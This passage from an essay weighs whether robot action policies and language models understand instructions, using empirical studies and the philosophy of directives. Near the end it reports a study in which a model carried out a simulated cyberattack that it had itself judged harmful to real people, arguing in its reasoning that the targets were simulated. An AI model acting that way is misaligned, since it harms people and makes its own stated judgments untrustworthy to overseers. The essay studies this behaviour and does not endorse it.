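Jiang and colleagues then looked for the new instruction inside π0.5 and GR00T. Using probes on the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, they could identify almost perfectly which object the instruction named. This accuracy is unsurprising, because the activity at the position of the word "milk" should differ from the activity when the word there is "ketchup". The result shows that the network retains the word, but not that it has connected the word with the carton on the table.

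The researchers also read off the movements each network was predicting at intermediate stages of its processing. Naming another visible object changed these predictions more than naming something that wasn't there. So the new word did affect how the networks arrived at a movement, but usually not enough to change which object the arm reached for.

Other measurements are consistent with this. By one estimate, the instruction made up 26% to 28% of what the movement-producing part of π0.5 took in on LIBERO, and less than 10% on the real robot. Before π0.5 was trained on the tasks, its network's activity was similar for instructions that named the same object, but after training, activity in the middle layers was similar for instructions given in the same scene. Jiang and colleagues say that these measurements do not establish what causes the failures.

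### Two routes from words to movement

A network can contain information that doesn't control its behavior, either because the part that produces movements barely uses it or because something else has a stronger influence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found evidence of a stronger influence in π0.5. They kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the named object and another object. Five of the six policies they tested almost always closed the gripper where the named object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

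Words can affect the movements of π0.5 by two routes. In the image route, the parts of the network that process the picture take in the object's name, and the parts that produce movements then read the result. This route can carry information about where the object is now. In the direct route, the movement parts read the instruction without going through the picture. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn:

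| Route blocked | Attempts that reached the moved object |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Image route | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route | 64 of 200 |

The first figure is 29, not 42, because this count left out cases where the arm might have been heading for a place it had learned from another task.

When the image route was blocked, the arm never reached the moved object, so π0.5 had been using the object's current position. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of successes, so that route had been sending the arm to the old place. When the objects were in their usual places, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. Both routes had led to the same spot in training, so nothing in training taught the network which one to rely on.

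Ben's mistake about "boils" and the oven timer was similar. In the direct route, "milk" works more like the name of a place than of a drink. Nobody could have noticed this from the robot's successes, because the milk was always in that place.

The two studies seem to disagree about π0.5. When Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction but not the scene, three policies went to the location of the original task, much as Jiang and colleagues found. But π0.5 mostly went to where the newly named object had been in training. The results would be compatible if the original object was often in that place. For example, a robot told to pick up the milk would go to the milk's usual place and pick up the ketchup there instead.

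The studies also differ on whether π0.5 can find the object that the instruction names. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the instruction asks for barbecue sauce but the network's attention stays on the tomato sauce. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 is bad at locating the barbecue sauce from its name, but good at locating the soup and the butter. So the policy seems to fail in at least two ways: sometimes it doesn't find the named object, and sometimes it finds the object but the arm goes elsewhere.

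### Where the words do matter

These policies must still be getting something important from the words of an instruction. Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with random sentences, like "The rusty lamp is resting next to the pizza." On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene allows several tasks, success at the original task fell from 98.0% to 11.7% for π0.5 and from 97.5% to 4.0% for GR00T. The other two policies did about as badly, and all four lost roughly nine tenths of their successes.

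But they may not have understood the meaning. A policy that treated each whole sentence as an arbitrary label for a task would also fail when someone changed the label.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked more closely at which words matter in instructions to π0.5 and GR00T. They substituted synonyms or more general words, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that weren't in the scene, or removed the instruction. They then used patching to measure how much each change affected the predicted movements.

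Reversing directions had by far the largest effect in the early layers of both policies. Naming an absent object had little effect, even though it makes the task impossible. In GR00T, the effect was about as large as that of using a synonym, which doesn't change the task.

The results for π0.5 are less certain. Wulff and Cangelosi relied mainly on a fast approximation to patching and checked it against the full method. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For direction words in π0.5, the methods gave effects with opposite signs. The researchers also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could tell that a word had changed the movement but not whether the change was correct.

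A policy can respond to a word for the wrong reason. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that had learned to associate "red" with moving down. When the researchers put the red object at the top, the word made the arm move the wrong way. The policies had been trained on all the objects and positions, so they could already make the necessary movements.

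### Making the instruction count

If robots ignore instructions because they can guess the task from the scene, one remedy is to train them on scenes that allow several tasks. *CAST* (2025) adds examples with alternative instructions to the training data. When a scene allowed several tasks, a policy with this extra training succeeded twice as often as one without it.

New data is expensive, so Lian and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method rewards the network when the scene and its planned action together predict the instruction better than the scene alone. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *APT* that this method did better than π0.5 when the instruction named a different object, but worse when the objects had moved. Perhaps the policy relied so heavily on the words that it made less use of the picture.

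Fang and colleagues didn't retrain the original policy. At each step they predict one movement with the instruction, m₁, and another without it, m₀, and then exaggerate the difference:

m = m₀ + ω(m₁ − m₀)

Suppose the arm would move 2 cm to the left without the instruction and 2 cm to the right with it, a difference of 4 cm. If ω is 1.5, the arm moves −2 + 1.5 × 4 = 4 cm to the right. This method can make the robot perform worse, because it strengthens every effect of the instruction, including the pull towards an object's old place. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced successful reaches for a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. They instead strengthen the image route and suppress the direct one, which also requires no retraining.

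Vo and colleagues split the work between two systems. A vision-language model with no training in moving robots picks out the objects named in the instruction, and the program blanks out everything else. The robot policy receives only the shapes of the remaining objects, so it has nothing to grasp if the named object isn't there.

Xu and colleagues first train the part of the network that produces movements, using images and actions but no language, and add the instructions later.

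These are some of the results, all measured as the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Method | Test | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lian and colleagues | Real robot picking up vegetables | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| Fang and colleagues | New instructions in familiar scenes | 13.2% | 21.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Objects in new places | 16.6% | 40.8% |
| Vo and colleagues | Real robot leaving the wrong object alone | 10–15% | about 95% |
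| Xu and colleagues | Objects not seen in training | 56% | 84% |

The tests differ too much to compare the rows with each other. Some scores are still low even with the remedy, and the large gain for Vo and colleagues comes from a system in which the robot policy no longer has to find the object.

Xu and colleagues found that practising movements first made the policy better at following new instructions. This doesn't clearly support the repertoire requirement, because they measured whether the robot completed the task, and practice could improve that without improving its grasp of the words. They also argue that, during training, a network that hasn't yet learned to move damages the language abilities of the model it is attached to. If so, practice helped by protecting an understanding of language that the model had gained elsewhere.

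### New instructions in unfamiliar kitchens

More recent robots do better with unfamiliar requests. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later policy from Physical Intelligence that can follow a variety of open-ended instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. Besides a one-sentence instruction, its training recordings came with descriptions of the next step (such as "open the fridge door"), pictures of how the scene should soon look, and notes on how fast and how well the robot had done the task. The words therefore changed during the task, which made them more useful to the network.

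A person can also coach π0.7 through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, by telling it each step. The researchers can then train a second network on the coaching so that the robot does the whole task by itself. During the coaching, the person works out the steps, and the robot has to connect each instruction with something it can already do, much as Riveland and Pouget's small networks built a new task from practised parts, but with real objects. This is good evidence that a robot can follow new instructions. The evidence would be stronger if the robot reliably did something different in the same kitchen when the request changed.

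### Skill without following

The experiments show that motor skill isn't sufficient for following instructions. Fang and colleagues tested a real robot with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape and need the same grip, so a lack of skill in a new scene wouldn't explain why π0.5 sometimes reached for the wrong one. In simulation, when they removed the object used in each scene's familiar task, average success on the new instructions doubled from 20% to 40%. The policies had often had the skill to carry out the new instruction but had moved toward the familiar object instead.

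Some of these failures may not be failures to understand, so whether skill is sufficient for understanding is a slightly different question. An arm that goes to the milk's usual place hasn't connected the word "milk" with milk. But when π0.5 locates the butter and the arm goes elsewhere, this looks more like goal neglect. The comparison is limited, because people with goal neglect can say what the rule was, whereas the evidence about π0.5 comes from its attention and from blocking its routes.

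These tests don't show whether understanding an instruction requires motor skill, because nearly all the policies had practised the movements they needed. Answering that question would require testing a hearer that hadn't. Fang and colleagues point out that their method can't create a skill that a policy lacks, so a robot without the skill would fail these tests. The paralysed woman would fail them too, so failing doesn't show a lack of understanding.

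The vision-language model in Vo and colleagues' system is closer to the right test. It was not trained to control an arm, but it identified the named object well enough for the robot to succeed about 80% of the time with seven other objects on the table. This suggests that a system can work out which object a speaker means without being able to pick it up. A defender of the skill requirement can reply that finding the ketchup is only part of understanding "place ketchup in the bin", and that the robot policy, which was trained to control the arm, supplied the rest.

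## Whether following an instruction means treating it as a reason

Suppose engineers fixed the robot arm so that it always reached for the object someone named. It would fetch the milk whether the speaker was the owner of the kitchen, a stranger at the window or an actor on the radio. A person would respond differently to each, and some philosophers think a hearer who can't tell the speakers apart hasn't fully understood the instruction.

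### The same words from different people

A clerk in a planning office finds a slip of paper on his desk that reads "Close the file on 12 Mill Lane." He knows exactly what would count as closing the file, but what he should make of the slip depends on who wrote it:

| Writer | What the slip is |
| --- | --- |
| His manager | A decision that he should carry out |
| The applicant | A wish that he may consider |
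| A colleague | Advice |
| Someone preparing a training exercise | An example, with nothing to do |

Dorschel argues in *What is it to Understand a Directive Speech Act?* that knowing the compliance conditions isn't enough to understand a directive. The hearer must also recognize that the speaker claims the authority to direct him, and know the social roles that make an act count as compliance. A guard who hears "let nobody in without permission" can't tell what would count as obeying until he knows whose permission is needed.

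According to an online summary of the paper, Dorschel relies on cases in which the hearer knows what would count as complying but either doesn't recognize the speaker's claim to authority or rejects it. Of these, only failing to recognize the claim looks like a failure to understand. If the applicant tells the clerk that taxpayers can give him orders, the clerk may reject the claim because he understands it.

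Searle and Vanderveken could answer much of this objection by saying that a clerk who doesn't know who wrote the slip understands its content but not its force.

Not every directive involves a claim to authority. Kissine describes William Alston's view that a speaker who issues a directive tries to oblige the hearer to do the act or acceptably justify not doing it. This fits the manager's slip but fits a colleague's advice badly, because the clerk can ignore advice without owing anyone an explanation. So the clerk needs to recognize what kind of claim the writer is making on him, which may be very modest.

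Checking a speaker's authority takes little understanding. A cash machine pays out only to someone who enters the right code, but this doesn't show that it knows what a bank account is. If recognizing authority is part of understanding, it must involve more than identifying who may give orders.

### What would make an order acceptable

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas holds that a hearer understands an utterance when he knows what would make it acceptable. To understand an order, he has to know both what would count as carrying it out and what could entitle the speaker to expect this of him. In one of his examples, a flight attendant tells a passenger to stop smoking. The passenger understands her fully only if he knows what kind of reason she could give, such as a safety regulation. He doesn't have to know the regulation itself or agree with it.

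This explains why the clerk can sensibly ask his manager "On what grounds?" but couldn't sensibly ask that of a gust of wind that blew the file shut. It also explains what the cash machine lacks, which is the ability to connect the code with any reason why the person who enters it should get the money.

One counterexample is a robber who says "Hands up!" The bank's customers understand him immediately, although he has no right to give them orders and doesn't pretend to have one. Habermas first said that in such cases the hearer has to know what sanctions the speaker can threaten. He later treated bare threats as limiting cases that depend on ordinary, justifiable orders. Perhaps nobody could use an imperative to threaten people if imperatives had no other use. But to understand the robber, each customer needs to know only that he has a gun. The example suggests that a hearer must know why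 the speaker expects to be obeyed, but that reason need not justify the order.

### Orders that displace other reasons

Joseph Raz was more interested in what it is to obey an order than to understand one. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives him good reasons to disobey. The soldier admits the friend may be right but says this doesn't matter, because it isn't for him to decide.

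Raz argues that an order is meant to give the hearer both a reason to do the act and a reason not to act on some of his other reasons. Raz calls the second an exclusionary reason. A request gives only the first, since the speaker wants the hearer to weigh it along with his other reasons.

As a rough picture, suppose the clerk's reasons for closing the file have a weight of 3 and his reasons for leaving it open have a weight of 5. If the applicant's request adds 1, the total for closing it is 4, and he should still leave it open. If his manager orders him to close it, his reasons for leaving it open no longer count, so he should close it.

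Critics object that an order might just be a very heavy reason, say one with a weight of 10. In that case, ten small objections with a weight of 2 each would outweigh it, whereas on Raz's view they wouldn't affect an order that excluded them. Raz's view seems to fit office work better, because a clerk who finds a tenth small drawback to a decision is no freer to ignore the decision than he was after the ninth. But exclusion has limits, since an order to close a file doesn't exclude the reasons against shredding evidence of a crime.

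Exclusionary reasons affect which reasons the hearer acts on, but they don't restrict what he thinks. The clerk can think his manager is wrong, say so, and still close the file. He can also understand the order and refuse it. So Raz's account implies that to understand an order, the hearer must know that the speaker wants him to treat it as an exclusionary reason, but not that he must treat it as one.

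### Whether anything has to matter to the hearer

John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." In later essays he connected caring with rules. A chess player who sees an opponent's rook move diagonally has to insist that something is wrong. If she is willing to let anything happen on the board, she isn't playing chess, even if all the moves so far have been legal. Applied to instructions, his argument would be:

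1. An instruction sets a standard that the hearer can meet or fail to meet.
2. The standard binds the hearer, as opposed to just describing what it does, only if it matters to the hearer whether it meets the standard.
3. Nothing matters to a computer.
4. So no instruction binds a computer.

The clerk is a useful test of the second premise. Suppose he is conscientious but doesn't care about planning or whether anyone on Mill Lane gets a garage. He checks every signature, closes the files his manager tells him to close, and stays late to reopen one if he finds he misread the address. Haugeland can say that the standard binds him, because doing the job correctly matters to him even though its purpose doesn't.

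Now suppose the clerk stops being conscientious, works only for his wages, and leaves mistakes alone if nobody will notice. He may still know exactly which files he closed wrongly, so he still understands his instructions, though he is no longer committed to them. The second premise may therefore be true of commitment, but the argument needs another premise to reach a conclusion about understanding.

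Haugeland could reply that the clerk still cares about his wages, and that a hearer who cared about nothing would have no reason to distinguish the right file from the wrong one. But this argument for the orientation requirement is much like the one from the arrow and the signpost, and it has the same gap.

A machine could also do the clerk's job. A program might refuse to close the file when the applicant tells it to. When the manager tells it to, it asks why, because an appeal appears to be pending. The manager replies that the applicant withdrew the appeal yesterday. The program checks this, closes the file, and then corrects another file in which it had made the same mistake.

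A program could fake some of this by printing "On what grounds?" after every third request. A more impressive program would respond appropriately to the answer, closing the file if the appeal really was over but not if the manager gave an irrelevant reason, such as the day of the week. This program would do what Habermas asks of a hearer and, by correcting a mistake that nobody had mentioned, something like what Haugeland's chess player does. Haugeland could still object that nothing matters to the program, but if it reliably notices and corrects failures, he would have to explain what caring adds to its understanding. The example of the clerk who works only for wages suggests that caring may add nothing.

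### Whose instructions count for a language model

Companies that develop language models have had to decide whose instructions the models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by where they come from:

1. **Root:** fixed rules in the document itself, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** rules that only OpenAI can set or change.
3. **Developer:** instructions from companies and programmers who build products on the model.
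4. **User:** requests from the people who use those products.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that the context can override, such as not swearing, which gives way if a user wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

Text that the user quotes and output from tools such as a web browser have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it to them. If a user asks for a summary of a letter that ends with "reply by Friday", the model should include the deadline in the summary, not write a reply.

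This ranking resembles Raz's account more than weighing. When two instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one with higher authority rather than work out which has stronger reasons behind it.

OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and concluded that the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. But the company now puts more weight on what people mean. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in cases that instructions don't cover.

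The new version also warns against too much judgment. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticizes both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For instance, if a user is about to send an angry email that he would regret on reflection, the model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would decide as his decision. The clerk does the same when he tells his manager that closing the file is a mistake and then closes it.

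Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document, used in training, that sets out the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude is supposed to defer because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, and not only because it is told to. Raz justifies authority similarly, arguing that people should obey when they would do better by following someone else's decisions than by following their own.

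These documents describe what the companies want. They don't show that any model treats instructions as reasons, or even that any model can reliably tell which text has authority.

### Issued and quoted instructions

People rarely confuse giving an order with mentioning one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the difference with the words "Output the token BLUE", where a token is a piece of text. A model given this instruction should produce "BLUE", but if someone quotes the words and asks whether they are a command, the model should just say that they are.

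*Find the Intention of Instruction* (Moon, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models respond to the user's instruction or to other instructions in the text. In each of 631 examples, the model was given a piece of writing and four instructions, and had to pick the only one that could have produced the writing. A model could go wrong by picking another of the four, or by not picking at all, for instance by writing a poem because one of the options was to write one.

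The table shows the results for four of the 11 models when the three wrong options were chosen at random, and when they closely resembled the right one but differed in a detail, such as the number of sentences:

| Model | Picked any option (random) | Picked the right one (random) | Picked any option (similar) | Picked the right one (similar) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 53.3% | 47.7% | 31.1% | 11.3% |
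| Llama-3-8B | 81.7% | 75.7% | 73.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 79.0% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 95.3% | 97.9% | 48.7% |

Moon and colleagues report that Mistral and Gemma, another small model, frequently carried out one of the listed instructions. The failures to pick also include refusals and instructions the models made up, so the table doesn't show how often each mistake occurred. In a pilot, the researchers noticed that models were more likely to follow very long options, and they left those out, which probably made the test easier.

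When the options were similar, GPT-4o almost always chose one, as the user had asked, but it chose correctly only about half the time. It could identify which instruction was addressed to it even when it couldn't identify which of the others matched the text. All these models are old by now, and the best of them already made few mistakes about which instruction to follow.

There is a little evidence about what happens inside a model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 300 texts from a collection of instructions and 300 from a collection of user text. A measure of the difference between the two sets of activity rose from 0.61 at the start of processing to 0.91 about a quarter of the way through, then fell to 0.76 at the end. So the model partly separated the two kinds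 of text and then partly lost the separation. But the collections may also differ in topic or style, and the measure can't show whether the model was tracking who was speaking.

More recently, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 texts to edit. Below each text was a comment the user had supposedly typed after pasting it, and nothing marked where the text ended and the comment began. The comments didn't ask for anything. In one case the user had pasted a technical question and added, "I barely slept last night." DeepSeek V4 Pro returned a question that included the words "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified."

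Every model made this mistake sometimes. These are the rates for five of them:

| Model | Comment on the next line | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction to leave out the rest | Comment that fits the text, without markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |
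| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 25.0% |

An extra blank line before the comment didn't significantly help any model. Markers helped 19 of the 20 models, and adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers nearly eliminated the mistake in most of them. So the models could usually follow a marked boundary but were worse at inferring an unmarked one. Without markers, Llama-3.1-8B made the mistake least often, even though it is one of the smaller and older models, so the mistake isn't just a sign of low general ability.

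A human editor would also have only the wording to judge by, and might well keep a comment that someone typed under some code. But most editors would realize that the writer of the remark about sleep was talking to them. Missing this is a failure to recognize who is speaking to whom, although no instruction is involved.

It could affect instructions too. Under the 2025 Model Spec, plain text in a user's message has the user's authority but quoted text has none, so a model must work out which text is quoted before it can apply the rule. Developers can help by marking where quoted text begins and ends. Panthi and colleagues note that one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now does this for longer pastes, though 100 of their 300 examples would be too short to be marked.

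### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

A model may know whose instructions count, and what they rule out, without acting accordingly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated reruns of a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack that it said, when asked separately, would harm real people. Six of the seven models tested showed this gap, though for some it depended on exactly what the researchers asked.

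A model that calls an act harmful and then does it can still understand what it said. People who know that lying is wrong sometimes lie, and nobody concludes that they don't know what "wrong" means. By that standard, the models understood their judgments but weren't guided by them. The objection that a model had only recited its judgment, like Ryle's man with the distance to Henley, would be convincing if the judgment never affected what the model did in any setting.

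Goal neglect is a similar case, but people with goal neglect don't argue themselves out of the rule. Mythos 5 often did something like that in its written reasoning, using bad arguments that the people it was attacking were simulated. If it relied on that conclusion while it was acting, it wasn't acting against its judgment at the time, because it had made a different judgment that happened to suit the task. A clerk who wants to go home may likewise convince himself that a doubtful signature is genuine, although he would have rejected it if a colleague had shown it to him.

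Raz's account suggests that one remedy for this kind of failure is to forbid acting on the convenient conclusion. OpenAI's new Model Spec contains such a rule. According to Mowshowitz, it tells models to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task shows signs of being a simulation. A model that followed this rule could still suspect that the people were simulated, but it wouldn't be allowed to act on the suspicion. A model might, however, state the rule correctly and then find an argument that it didn't apply.
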